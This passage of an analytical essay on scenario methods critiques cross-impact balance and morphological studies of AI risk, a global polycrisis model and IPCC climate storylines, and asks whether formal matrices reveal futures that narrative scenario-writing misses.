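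Each city received three scenarios. According to Venice International University, a partner in the project, two came from the cross-impact analysis and the third described the developments that local stakeholders considered most likely. The third gives readers a familiar point of comparison, but it also brings back the expected future, which formal selection is meant to keep from dominating. A team can make better use of such a scenario by working out which state it assumes for each driver and then running the balance test on it. If a driver fails, the stakeholders' expectations conflict with the scores, and either could be wrong.

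*Explorative scenarios of future urban mobility in Brussels* (Tori, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project that again went from a cross-impact matrix to raw scenarios and then to narrative workshops, each covering two scenarios. Mobilise's *Exploratory mobility scenarios for Brussels in 2050* presents the four finished scenarios. Each has a main narrative followed by the stories of four invented residents from different backgrounds, which show how the same transport system would affect different people. Adding such stories would suit the running example, whose drivers describe the country as a whole. In Future B, a shareholder in an AI company and a 25-year-old who has never earned a wage live under the same four states, and a single national narrative could easily leave one of them out.

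## What applications to AI and to global systems have done

Several teams have applied morphological analysis to AI, mostly in a less strict form. The closest application of cross-impact balances to AI is a model of the whole world, of which AI is only a small part.

### A survey about 14 drivers

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) built a morphological box with 14 drivers and more than 15 million configurations. All three worked at the US National Intelligence University. Kilian later devised the classes of structural risk used above to check a list of drivers. The journal *Futures* published the study in 2023, but the details here come from the preprint.

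They sent out a survey instead of convening a panel. They asked how likely each state of each driver was and what impact it would have on society and security. They invited people from AI companies (including OpenAI and DeepMind), universities, government, online forums about AI alignment, and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. The table gives each state's average impact, then its average likelihood, on a scale from 0 to 100.

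| Driver | States (impact, likelihood) |
| --- | --- |
| Capability | Low (41, 27); moderate (47, 62); ecology of interacting systems (32, 66); human-level general AI (74, 51) |
| Transition | Slow (20, 33); moderate, uncontrolled (60, 55); moderate, competitive (50, 55); fast (88, 45) |
| Diffusion | Decentralised (40, 49); several leading companies (56, 66); one centre (75, 38) |
| Arrival of high-level AI | Under 20 years (78, 42); 20 to 40 years (59, 66); over 40 years (34, 43) |
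| Accelerant | Unused computing power (71, 56); new insight (30, 71); embodiment or new data (47, 54) |
| Technical approach | Current (76, 50); new (34, 60); hybrid (42, 72) |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation (13, 37); isolation (60, 49); monopolies (71, 63); arms race (86, 67) |
| Dominant risk | Misuse (71, 62); failures (68, 74); structural (58, 61) |
| Technical risk | Misspecified goals (70, 74); power-seeking (84, 65); hidden goals learned in training (56, 57) |
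| Safety techniques | Current ones suffice (34, 42); new ones needed (55, 69); custom ones for each system (76, 53) |
| Developer | Coalition of states (15, 38); one country (39, 60); company or other institution (77, 70); individual (56, 31) |
| Region | US and Europe (20, 78); Asia-Pacific (66, 54); elsewhere (53, 27) |
| International governance | Weak (73, 44); moderate (34, 49); strong (15, 43) |
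| Companies' safety governance | Weaker (79, 39); moderate (29, 54); strong (12, 49) |

Respondents seem to have read "impact" as danger. Worldwide cooperation on AI would change a great deal, but its impact score is only 13. The regional scores also suggest a Western point of view, since high-level AI from the US or Europe gets 20 and the same technology from Asia gets 66.

The likelihood scores count against a story that dominated discussion of AI risk in the 2010s, in which a single project suddenly produces a superintelligence. A fast transition scores 45 and development confined to one centre scores 38, while development by several leading companies scores 66. Arms races and power-seeking AI score high on both questions.

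### Problems with the count

Kilian and colleagues report 47 states, but their table contains 46. So does their own multiplication, because four drivers have four states and ten have three:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

A 47th state in any of these drivers would have raised the total to at least 18.9 million.

They combined the states in pairs instead of assessing those 15 million configurations, and averaged the two states' scores. For example, human-level AI and a moderate, competitive transition average 62 for impact and 53 for likelihood. They report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones.

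That is more pairs than the states can form. The 46 states form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, and 54 of those join two states of the same driver, which leaves 981. Even 47 states would form at most 1,081. The most likely explanation is that the count includes three "superintelligence scenarios", which the appendix lists outside the 14 drivers. As a fifteenth driver, they would add 3 × 46 = 138 pairs and bring the total to 1,119. Similar labels also appear in the study's network analysis. Kilian and colleagues don't explain the figure, so this is a guess, and its total is still one pair short. If the guess is right, the screen for inconsistency removed no pairs of states from different drivers.

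### What the averages and correlations measure

The averaged likelihoods aren't probabilities that two states occur together. If human-level AI had a 51% chance and a competitive transition 55%, the chance of both would be 28% if they were independent and could never exceed 51%, but the average is 53. The original scores aren't probabilities either, since those for the three arrival periods add up to 151. Respondents scored each state separately, and the periods overlap, with the first ending in 2040 and the second starting in 2035.

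Averaging can also rank a contradictory pair of conditions above one that fits together naturally. Kilian and colleagues define low capability as AI that stays close to its 2022 level, and a fast transition as human-level AI that improves itself into superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These two can't both happen, yet their average likelihood is 36, while the average for low capability and a slow transition, which do fit together, is 30. A cross-consistency assessment would have removed the contradictory pair.

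Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the answers, drew them as a network, and took the links as signs that a change in one factor could affect another. Race dynamics and the type of developer, for instance, have a correlation of 0.993. But a respondent who gives high scores to everything raises many of the correlations. Correlations also have no direction, so they can't show whether an arms race makes governments develop AI themselves or the reverse. They would be more useful for planning a workshop. Answers about a fast transition and an arrival more than 40 years away have a strong negative correlation, so a panel should probably discuss that pair early.

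The last step used k-means clustering, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups by similarity, to group pairs with similar scores. A pair about regions and a pair about safety techniques could therefore land in the same group even if the states they describe would never occur together. Kilian and colleagues then matched each state to the group where it scored highest and wrote up four futures.

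### Four futures from mild to severe

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward after the pandemic, and the big AI companies lose their global lead. AI remains weak, cyberattacks are the main danger, and independent researchers look for a new technical approach. High-level AI arrives after about 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: technology companies become monopolies and take over power from nation states. AI is only moderately capable but changes society faster than institutions can adapt, so structural risk dominates. High-level AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
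- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general intelligence emerges from many AI systems communicating with one another. The main worry is that a spread-out network will pursue the wrong goals and be hard to control. The dates are the same as in *Accelerating Change*.
- *Emergence*: in an arms race, a secretive project outside the West finds that existing computers can support a sudden jump in ability. A power-seeking system appears before 2042. Kilian and colleagues call this future somewhat unlikely but give it the highest impact.

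The futures range from mild to severe, as expected when an algorithm groups scores for impact and likelihood. The study doesn't test whether each future is internally consistent. In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, AI is both widely distributed and controlled by several leading companies, which are separate states in the survey. Kilian and colleagues also call it a low-capability future, although they told respondents that this kind of AI ecology could reach superhuman ability.

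*Accelerating Change* combines corporate monopolies and international competition with improving governance and safety standards. Kilian and colleagues welcome this combination, noting that similar scenarios often leave it out. It may be a real discovery, or governance may have been placed in this group only because its scores were middling. A panel could still find out by checking every pair of states in the four finished futures. Each future has 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so at a minute per pair, all four would take about six hours.

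Their ratings of the futures' likelihood need even more caution. *Shadow Intelligent Networks* is rated between somewhat and very likely, but it combines 14 states. If each state had a 70% chance and they were independent, all 14 would occur together less than 1% of the time.

The study still produced a broad public list of drivers, with written definitions and scores from dozens of people, which earlier arguments about AI lacked. Anyone who disagrees with a score can replace it. The list included structural risk alongside misuse and failures, and it led to one future in which the danger comes from corporate power and the pace of change instead of a rogue machine. Kilian and colleagues also disclosed that respondents with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered answers than the specialists.

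### How the timeline answers have aged

In 2022, the survey's favourite answer to when AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks was 20 to 40 years, with 66 points against 42 for anything sooner. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) draws on consultations with experts from government, universities and industry about what could plausibly happen by 2030. In three of its five scenarios, AI matches or outperforms most people at most cognitive tasks by then, a decade before the end of the survey's earliest period. The report estimates no probabilities, so the comparison shows only what experts now treat as plausible, not what they expect.

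*Balancing Act* has aged worst of the four futures because it assumes that AI makes only marginal progress from its 2022 level, an assumption that has already proved false. *Emergence*, which Kilian and colleagues considered least likely, is the only one dated early enough to fit the three British scenarios.

### A government box with 32 configurations

The British scenarios began with a morphological box. In 2023, a team at the Government Office for Science worked with more than 70 experts and chose five drivers: AI capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme states, which made 2⁵ = 32 configurations. The team tested the states against one another and kept 13 configurations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

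This is much closer to the standard method than averaging survey scores is. The box held only 32 configurations, fewer than the 40 items in the pair check, so the experts could have read every configuration. The vote is harder to assess. It brought in knowledge that no selection rule contains, but people asked to pick informative futures may favour ones they already know how to discuss.

For the 2026 update, the team moved the effect on jobs out of the driver for AI use, because the driver had mixed that effect with how widely people use AI. The team also replaced the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5. Six drivers with five levels allow 15,625 configurations, but the methods chapter doesn't describe a new screening. The team rewrote all five scenarios and added a theme, an economic boom in which people keep control of most tasks, to balance risks against opportunities.

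The update generally assumes that more capable AI will spread further, and none of its five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. It acknowledges that laws, culture or limited access could produce this combination, with fewer job losses as a result. A full list of configurations would have exposed this gap, and the team would have needed a reason to leave the combination out.

They also exclude any response by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. This makes sense for stress tests, but it removes the feedback between work and policy that Futures A, B and C of the running example depend on.

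### Nine yes-or-no drivers

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios: AI progress stalls, a few companies dominate, countries cooperate, an arms race begins, or AI takes off. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also published an account of how the team built the scenarios. The team enumerated combinations but then relied heavily on judgement to narrow them down.

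The team started with 25 candidate drivers and kept nine, each with two states, yes and no. The nine include automated AI research, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful models that anyone can download, and a binding international safety agreement. Nine drivers give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. The team looked for pairs and triples of states to exclude because they were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210 configurations. The team sorted the remaining configurations into about ten types and revised the types over several months with comments from 20 outside experts, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson.

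One exclusion removes more than the team seems to have intended. Unless there is an international agreement, it rules out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everybody, with an American lead over China of less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese, because an American company that is behind China also counts as less than a year ahead. The exclusion deletes 64 configurations, including every future in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year without an agreement.

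The team also excluded futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible and left them out only because futures with misuse seemed more useful to policymakers. This removes a quarter of the 512 configurations. The loss matters little to a reader looking for dangers, but someone deciding whether to restrict such models gets no scenario in which they turn out to be safe.

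The choice of drivers matters more for structural risk. The team wanted drivers to be as causally independent as possible, so it dropped job losses because other drivers cause them, and public backlash because it causes other drivers. Independent drivers make a compact morphological box with fewer conflicting pairs. But when jobs affect politics and politics affects AI, the dropped drivers connect the remaining ones.

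In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue that scenarios of how AI develops should be considered together with scenarios of the world it enters. They use the history of atomic technology to show that an invention's effects depend on when and where it appears.

### The polycrisis model

The largest relevant application of cross-impact balances is the Cascade Institute's model of a global polycrisis, which is a set of crises that make one another worse, such as a pandemic, a war and a rise in food prices. The institute first described the model with ten drivers, and later versions have 11. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of version 2.5, which models the world in 2040.

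Five drivers are social (the economy, political systems, world order, inequality and conflict) and six are material (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology). Each has three to five states, which gives 4,050,000 configurations. The team prepared for 18 months and filled in 1,832 scores in the spring of 2025. Only 11 configurations passed the balance test.

Ten of these are worse than the present. Nine, which the team groups as "Illiberal Decline", combine low growth and high inequality, and nearly all of them have illiberal governments and war or widespread violence. In the tenth, "Mad Max", states and economies have collapsed. The eleventh, "Hope", combines strong democracies with guided growth, clean energy and low inequality, though the planet still warms by 2.5 to 4 °C.

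All nine Illiberal Decline futures have a consistency value of 0, but the full results suggest that they are less fragile than this value implies. The nine fall into four groups, and the futures in each group differ on only one driver. Two of them, for example, are identical except that the planet warms by more than 4 °C in one and by 2.5 to 4 °C in the other. A driver's scores come only from the other ten drivers, which are the same here, so both futures can be consistent only if the two warming levels have the same score. The matrix therefore doesn't determine how much the planet warms in this future. If a small change in the scores broke the tie, one of the two futures would disappear and the other would remain. The 11 results are therefore closer to six distinct futures, four of them versions of decline.

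Mad Max has a consistency value of 1 and Hope has 2. Homer-Dixon and colleagues measure stability differently, by adding up the impact scores of all the chosen states. On that measure, Mad Max (116) scores higher than Hope (81). The two rankings differ because a state can have a high score while a rival state's score is almost as high. The lead over the rival seems the better guide to what could push the world out of a future.

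### A basin that keeps changing size

The team also used succession to count how many configurations lead to each future, and the counts have changed considerably with each presentation of the model. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar that November, gives rounded figures. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) and *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) give later ones.

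| Version | Futures that pass | Configurations leading to Hope | Configurations leading to collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5, August 2025 | 11 | 11,118 | 539,844 |
| Webinar, November 2025 | 11 | about 100,000 | about 500,000 |
| 3.0, April 2026 | 11 | 51,733 | 688,451 |
| Slides, August 2026 | 10 | about 67,000 | 677,000 |

The largest figure for Hope is nine times the smallest. A change in the succession rule probably explains part of this difference. In version 2.5, all failing drivers moved at once. The 11 basins add up to only 3,590,253 configurations, so the other 11% presumably ended in cycles. In version 3.0, only the most strained driver moves, and only between states that the team considers reachable from each other. Some details of the futures also changed, so the rule can't explain the whole difference.

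The new rule allows losses to happen faster than repairs, a feature that the methods for modelling change over time mostly lacked. In the team's illustration for the economy, growth can turn into unmanaged failure in one step, but recovery takes two. The illustrated losses are still reversible.

In the August slides, Homer-Dixon concludes that most of humanity's likely futures are bad and that today's world will slide into decline if nobody intervenes. The first claim treats the number of configurations that lead to a future, its basin size, as a measure of how likely that future is, which it isn't. The second claim is easier to defend because it concerns a single starting point, but it still depends on the scores and the succession rule. He also calls the Hope future "neither speculative nor aspirational" because it follows from nearly two thousand scientifically grounded judgements. If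 those judgements are right, they show only that such a world would sustain itself.

The search for routes to Hope is more modest and probably more useful. Each configuration in Hope's basin is a possible policy target because, according to these scores, the remaining changes would follow without further intervention. In version 3.0, one target is only four steps from the present, two social and two material. But the count weights every step equally, and restoring a democracy could take far more effort than improving a transport system.

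### AI's small part in the model

As of version 3.0, AI has no driver of its own. The closest is information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged. In version 2.5, managed rollout occurs in three of the 11 futures. One is Hope, and the other two combine it with international war and high inequality. On these scores, managing the technology carefully isn't enough by itself to prevent a bad future. But the driver is too broad to show whether AI has taken over paid work or who owns the AI. One of the main futures in the August slides, "High-tech Autocracy", sounds relevant, but its name doesn't show how the technology keeps the autocrats in power.

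The team also tested the model by teaching Anthropic's Claude how the model worked and asking for a new matrix with reasons for the scores, which took eight hours. According to Homer-Dixon, 40% of Claude's scores were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. Claude's matrix produced six self-supporting futures, five of them bad and one almost the same as Hope.

This compares human and machine scores directly, which the study of Germany's energy transition with simulated experts didn't do. The 86% needs a baseline, though, because a matrix of zeros would also come within one point of every −1, 0 and 1 in the team's matrix. The remaining 14% is about 250 scores that differ by at least two points. The reappearance of Hope is more interesting, because it happened despite hundreds of disagreements. It may also reflect a belief, held by the team and expressed in Claude's training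 texts, that democracy, equality and clean technology support one another.

The model is unfinished. In November 2025, the team was preparing a paper for *Nature* and 200 pages explaining its scores. The synopsis of version 2.5 includes the whole matrix, but in April 2026 Homer-Dixon was still promising to publish the explanations. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* page describes the goal as an open model that other groups can modify. If they can, adding a proper driver for AI would be an obvious first change. If the information technology driver were kept, an AI driver with four states would have to be scored against 45 existing states, which would take 4 × 45 = 180 scores in each direction, or 360 in total.

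### No cross-impact study of structural AI risk

No published cross-impact balance study of structural AI risk seems to exist.

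## Do the methods find futures that storytelling misses?

There is no cross-impact study of structural AI risk to examine, so evidence on whether a matrix reveals neglected futures has to come from climate and energy research, where scenario writers have used both approaches for more than a decade. That evidence is thinner than the method's advocates suggest, and most of it comes from them.

### An audit of the climate storylines

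In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of emissions scenarios for the twenty-first century. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) describes how the scenario team worked. The team picked two uncertainties: whether the world would globalise or split into regions, and whether it would pursue conventional growth or sustainable development. The four combinations became storylines called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The team then decided as a group what population, economic growth, energy use, fuels and land use would look like in each storyline. In A2, for example, regions rely on themselves, economic growth is slower and the population keeps rising. The team also split A1 by energy source into fossil fuels (A1FI), non-fossil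 sources (A1T) and a balance of the two (A1B).

The IPCC presented these futures as equally plausible. Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes how she tested that claim for her doctorate. She turned the storylines into a cross-impact matrix and used it to score both the official scenarios and combinations of states that appear in no official storyline. She and Elmar Kriegler later published the test in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012).

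The four storylines varied widely in consistency. Some described trends that reinforce one another over the long term, while others described temporary stages. The A1T scenarios, which have the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when Schweizer raised the scores for the influence of global environmental policy on energy systems. These scenarios therefore depended on a policy factor that the official set did not treat as a separate driver, and she recommends adding it. Futures with very carbon-intensive development were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the scores. Schweizer and Kriegler conclude that the official set contained too few of these carbon-intensive futures.

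Finding that a set of scenarios has too few fossil-fuelled futures is weaker than finding that it has none. The storytellers had thought of such a future, since A1FI is one. They had drafted two versions, one based on coal and one on oil and gas, which were combined into a single group in the published set after the IPCC's final plenary session. Part of the gap therefore came from how people selected and presented the scenarios. An audit is still useful in such a case because it gives readers a reason to ask why a well-supported future has so little space, but it doesn't show that the experts had failed to think of that future.

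Schweizer also writes that her result anticipated real emissions, which had been following the highest rates the IPCC considered. The observations she cites appeared between 2006 and 2008, and she finished her doctorate in 2010. Anyone filling in a matrix in those years could have known about them, so the match is not a successful forecast. A few years of emissions would also be weak evidence about scenarios that run to 2100.

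In *Telling better stories*, a commentary on the published test, Kemp-Benedict (2012) judged that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios and that even the best writing teams could benefit from it. He also noted that consistency is only one of several aims of a scenario exercise. In *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, Song, Zhang and Lu have since applied the same kind of test to energy scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality.

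### One and a half million climate futures

The next round was the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, futures that differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate. The framework specified five types. In three, the two difficulties are both low, both medium or both high. In the other two, one difficulty is much greater than the other. Schweizer and O'Neill applied cross-impact balances while climate researchers were still developing the set. Lloyd and Schweizer use that study for their worked example.

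The researchers asked 74 experts which social and economic factors mattered most, and 25 replied in time. From the replies they identified 13 drivers, including income, population, extreme poverty, energy intensity and the quality of governance. Each driver could follow a low, medium or high trend, which made 3¹³ = 1,594,323 possible configurations. The cross-impact matrix needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 scores. Nineteen experts supplied them, each scoring only the parts close to their own field. Those who attended workshops each gave 108 scores in an hour or less. At that rate, one full matrix takes 13 hours of expert time or less, far less than users' complaints about workload suggest. That figure leaves out preparation and discussion.

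Schweizer and O'Neill kept the 1,000 most consistent configurations, whose largest shortfalls ranged from 0 to 9 points, compared with 93 or more for the worst. (These points are on a different scale from the running example's, since 12 influences between −3 and 3 could not produce a shortfall above 72.) They then rated how difficult each configuration's trends would make emissions cuts and adaptation, and sorted the 1,000 into the five types.

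All five types appeared, but in 850 of the 1,000 configurations the two difficulties were at a similar level. In the scores, poor governance worsens poverty and education, both directly and through other drivers, and this effect separated the worlds that would struggle to adapt from those that would cope. The oddest result was a divided world with strong innovation and clean energy but poor governance and only moderate improvements in incomes and education. Innovation in this world could go entirely into cutting emissions, whereas earlier writing on the pathways had suggested it would help at least as much with adaptation.

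This study is weaker evidence about storytelling than the first because it had no finished set of stories to compare with the matrix. The framework had fixed the five types in advance, and the calculation produced the configurations that fell into them. The number in each type also depended on later choices. Schweizer and O'Neill revised their ratings several times, left out two drivers that distorted the sorting, and found that different weights could move futures from one type to another. They published these choices and tested alternatives, which a group writing stories rarely does.

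A new future can also come from starting again with different people. Tschumi et al. (2026), in *Advancing national shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, developed Swiss versions of the pathways from scratch, with participants from different groups in society and repeated quality checks. They produced a future that the global set lacks, which they call "Frugal Switzerland". It could have come from Swiss conditions, the participants or the procedure. The same doubt applies to Schweizer and Kriegler, who revisited the old storylines with different people and in a later decade, as well as with a new method.

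### What users of the method report

In their 2020 review, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues compared 16 studies, published between 2008 and 2019, that combined stories about society with energy models. These studies can't show which way of writing stories works better, because they differ in almost everything else. Their subjects range from the British power grid to steel production in China and Germany, and their models range from spreadsheets to optimisation programs. Some teams borrowed their stories from other projects.

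For a closer look at cross-impact balances, the review draws on 13 reports and sorts their statements into seven strengths and seven challenges. The strengths are:

- more coherent and consistent stories
- sets of stories that leave out fewer important futures
- reasoning that other people can trace, repeat and revise
- less subjectivity, including less wishful thinking
- insight into how social and technical changes amplify or restrain each other
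- a matrix that preserves what the experts believed
- easier discussion between disciplines and with lay people

The challenges are:

- the time it takes
- the small number of drivers a team can handle
- the loss of inconsistent futures that would have been worth discussing
- subjectivity that remains, and that the numbers can hide
- limits of the approach, which cannot replace quantitative models and handles influences involving a third factor poorly
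- the need for experienced organisers and well-prepared participants
- the need for other methods to choose drivers beforehand and select scenarios afterwards

Most of the people making these judgements had developed or used the method. Weimer-Jehle, who invented it, sorted their statements with five co-authors. The review names five studies in its sample that fed cross-impact stories into energy models, and four of them share at least one author with the review. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues say they can't tell how far publication bias (successes reaching print more often than failures) explains the favourable reports. They ask researchers to publish more of their problems and partial failures.

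The challenges users report therefore deserve more trust than the strengths, since people have little reason to invent drawbacks in a method they chose. Some of the strengths can be checked directly. For example, anyone can repeat the calculation from a published matrix. It is harder to establish whether the resulting futures are better, and satisfied users are not in a good position to know.

In one of the reports, the matrix helped by removing futures rather than finding new ones. Vögele and his co-authors studied the future cost of making steel, and found that simply combining the possible developments, without using the matrix to remove some of the results, would have led to misleading conclusions. Enumeration alone produces many unfamiliar combinations, most of them not worth considering.

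The review therefore recommends cross-impact balances for projects that need consistent, traceable stories or wide coverage of the possibilities. It suggests ordinary group discussion for projects that have little time, are meant to express visions or can't train their participants.

### Moving the subjectivity into the scores

Lloyd and Schweizer make the most detailed case that cross-impact balances are more objective than group storytelling, and they distinguish seven meanings of "objective." They make this claim only about scientific assessments such as the IPCC's, not about business or military planning. A company may only want its managers to think more broadly, but climate scientists feed the scenarios into models and publish the output as science.

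One complaint about storytelling is that its results are hard to reproduce. Joseph Alcamo, who devised the practice of pairing stories with simulations, admitted that a group's assumptions usually stay unstated, so nobody else can reproduce its story. Lloyd and Schweizer add that the systems are too complex to hold in mind, that four stories are a tiny sample of the possibilities, and that human judgement is biased. In ten studies of overconfidence, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but in the typical study they were wrong about 30% of the time.

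An obvious objection is that experts have the same biases when they fill in a matrix as when they write a paragraph. Schweizer answers that breaking a large question into smaller ones is a recognised way to improve judgement, and that a person can consider how education affects income without imagining the whole world of 2100. This seems plausible, but evidence from scenario work would make it more convincing. Lloyd and Schweizer instead cite 136 studies from the debate Paul Meehl started over whether experts or formulas predict better, in which researchers could check the predictions.

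Lloyd and Schweizer also point to long-term energy forecasts, some of which were wrong by a factor of four. But they concede that it is unclear how much intuitive scenario-writing went into these forecasts, which came from elaborate computer models. The example shows that careful calculation doesn't make up for poor assumptions, and this applies equally to the cross-impact matrix.

The argument about groups is stronger, because people under pressure to agree often hold back contrary evidence. But cross-impact workshops can create the same pressure, and groups using either method can guard against it by having members work separately before they meet.

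The results are reproducible in the sense that anyone who runs the test on the same matrix gets the same list of futures, which no storytelling group can offer. But the scores in the matrix are human judgements, and a different panel may produce different ones. Because a scenario's consistency is calculated from those scores, Lloyd and Schweizer go too far when they write that its plausibility comes from demonstrated consistency and not from the subjective judgement of the people who wrote it.

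Ross, who uses the method himself, makes the related criticism that some studies in his field have used experts' scores to evaluate policies when the scores couldn't support that use.

Moving the subjectivity is still useful. In the running example, anyone who doubts Future B can change the score it depends on and rerun the test. A reader who doubts a narrative about the same future has to guess which assumptions it depends on, and the author can always reply that the reader misunderstood the story.

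### Societies that live with contradictions

A second objection is that the consistency test may rule out futures that later happen. Lloyd and Schweizer quote the scenario researchers Postma and Liebl, who find it striking how often events occur that scenario builders had left out or excluded as "inconsistent". Lloyd and Schweizer use the remark to support searching through more combinations. It does support that, but it also counts against any method that discards combinations for being inconsistent.

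A panel doing a cross-consistency assessment in advance might well have excluded pairs of conditions that went on to coexist for decades. The American founders declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, and slavery continued for another 89 years. China has combined communist party rule with a largely market economy for decades.

Cross-impact balances can handle contradictions somewhat better, because a conflict between two states is only one of the many scores they add up. Belief in equality hindered slavery, but plantation profits and the political power of slaveholders supported it. A matrix that included all of these could have shown slavery as self-supporting despite the contradiction. On this view, a contradiction that lasts for generations is a sign that other factors sustain it, and the panel has to identify them.

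The reply is good, but it is much easier to give afterwards. Once a supposedly inconsistent society has lasted fifty years, an analyst can always add the driver that explains it. A panel judging 2045 doesn't have the benefit of hindsight. If it adds a new influence whenever it dislikes the test's result, it can no longer learn anything from the test.

Schweizer interprets inconsistent scenarios as transitions, but the test doesn't show how long a transition takes. Suppose habit, professional rules and fear of lawsuits keep employers from replacing their staff for thirty years after AI becomes cheaper. The running example counts that arrangement as unstable, even though it would last for the rest of the working life of someone who is 35 when it begins.

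Allowing near failures keeps some of these futures in the analysis but makes the list longer. For workshops about what people want, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues suggest another remedy. Participants first describe the future they hope for without worrying about consistency, then use the matrix to see which influences work against it. The same procedure would work for feared futures. A panel could take any dangerous configuration that fails the consistency check, look up which drivers fail, and ask what would have to keep those drivers in their assumed states.

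### Searching for what the box leaves out

Scheele, Kearney and colleagues (2018), in *What Scenarios Are You Missing?*, propose using cross-impact balances to question scenarios that an organisation already accepts. They draw on poststructuralism, which examines how people's categories limit what they can think. They want researchers and planners to ask how a development got into a scenario, what the set of scenarios would look like without it, and which other developments were left out. Critics often call this kind of thinking impractical because it takes scenarios apart and builds nothing in their place, but with a cross-impact matrix a team can remove a development, run the test again and examine the new set of scenarios.

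Suppose that, in the running example, no one had thought of taxing AI profits and sharing them out, so that policy had only the states "limits" and "neither". The box would shrink from 24 configurations to 16, and with the remaining scores unchanged, only Futures A and C would pass. The result would be that people either keep their work and power or lose both. It would look rigorous, but it would miss a third possibility that the same scores allow in the full box.

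The experiment is easy because the missing state is known. A team that had forgotten it would get two futures and have no reason to doubt the result. The questions proposed by Scheele, Kearney and colleagues can prompt people to look for such gaps, but a person still has to think of the new state, perhaps while telling a story. The two methods are complementary because a narrative can introduce something nobody had listed, and the matrix can then show what else it would change.

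### Direct comparisons

In their review, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite three case studies that compare intuitive scenarios with cross-impact ones on the same subject. They are the climate test by Schweizer and Kriegler, a 2014 report by the Centre for Workforce Intelligence in London, and a 2018 conference paper by Jude Kurniawan on urban transport. The reviewers write that these studies seem to confirm that cross-impact balances regularly produce futures that intuitive groups overlook. Kurniawan has published with Schweizer, so two of the three studies come from closely connected researchers. None of the three tests the pair check of morphological analysis.

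Finding extra futures is also an easy test to pass. If a group writes four stories and a matrix yields 11 consistent configurations, the stories must miss at least seven of them, however good they are. The comparison would be more informative if both methods had to produce four futures. Even then, someone would have to judge whether the new ones were important or merely different. Ross, citing Rosen (2025) among others, argues that decision-makers need to know why outcomes differ as well as how much. By that standard, an unfamiliar future counts as a discovery only if the matrix shows which influences would produce it and a knowledgeable reader accepts those influences.

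One comparison between panels comes from Schweizer and O'Neill, who had enough experts to fill two versions of their matrix with partly different judgements. Both versions contained all five types of future and linked poor governance to difficulty in adapting. The versions differed on innovation, which was the basis of the divided world described above. The broad pattern was therefore fairly stable, but the most surprising detail depended on which experts supplied the scores. If that is typical, it weakens the method's main attraction, which is finding surprises.

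No published study seems to have randomly assigned comparable groups to different methods, given them the same problem, and had outsiders judge the results. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. One set of groups could write stories in the usual way, a second could receive a morphological box before writing, and a third could use both the box and a cross-impact matrix. All would have the same number of hours and submit the same number of futures, and the judges wouldn't know which group had produced which futures. The second set matters most, because it would show whether any benefit comes from the balance test or just from having a list of drivers and states. If the list is enough, teams could skip the thousand or more scores needed to fill in the matrix.

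A more demanding test would compare old scenario sets with what happened, but systematic attempts to do this for these methods are also missing. An analyst could take a matrix from 2010 and check whether the world of 2025 is among its consistent configurations. The matrix has to be an old one because people scoring it today would already know the outcome. A single country would prove little, since the real outcome could be one of several consistent configurations, or a temporary state that was correctly ruled out as inconsistent. With thirty or forty old matrices, an analyst could at least check whether consistent configurations came true more often than inconsistent ones.
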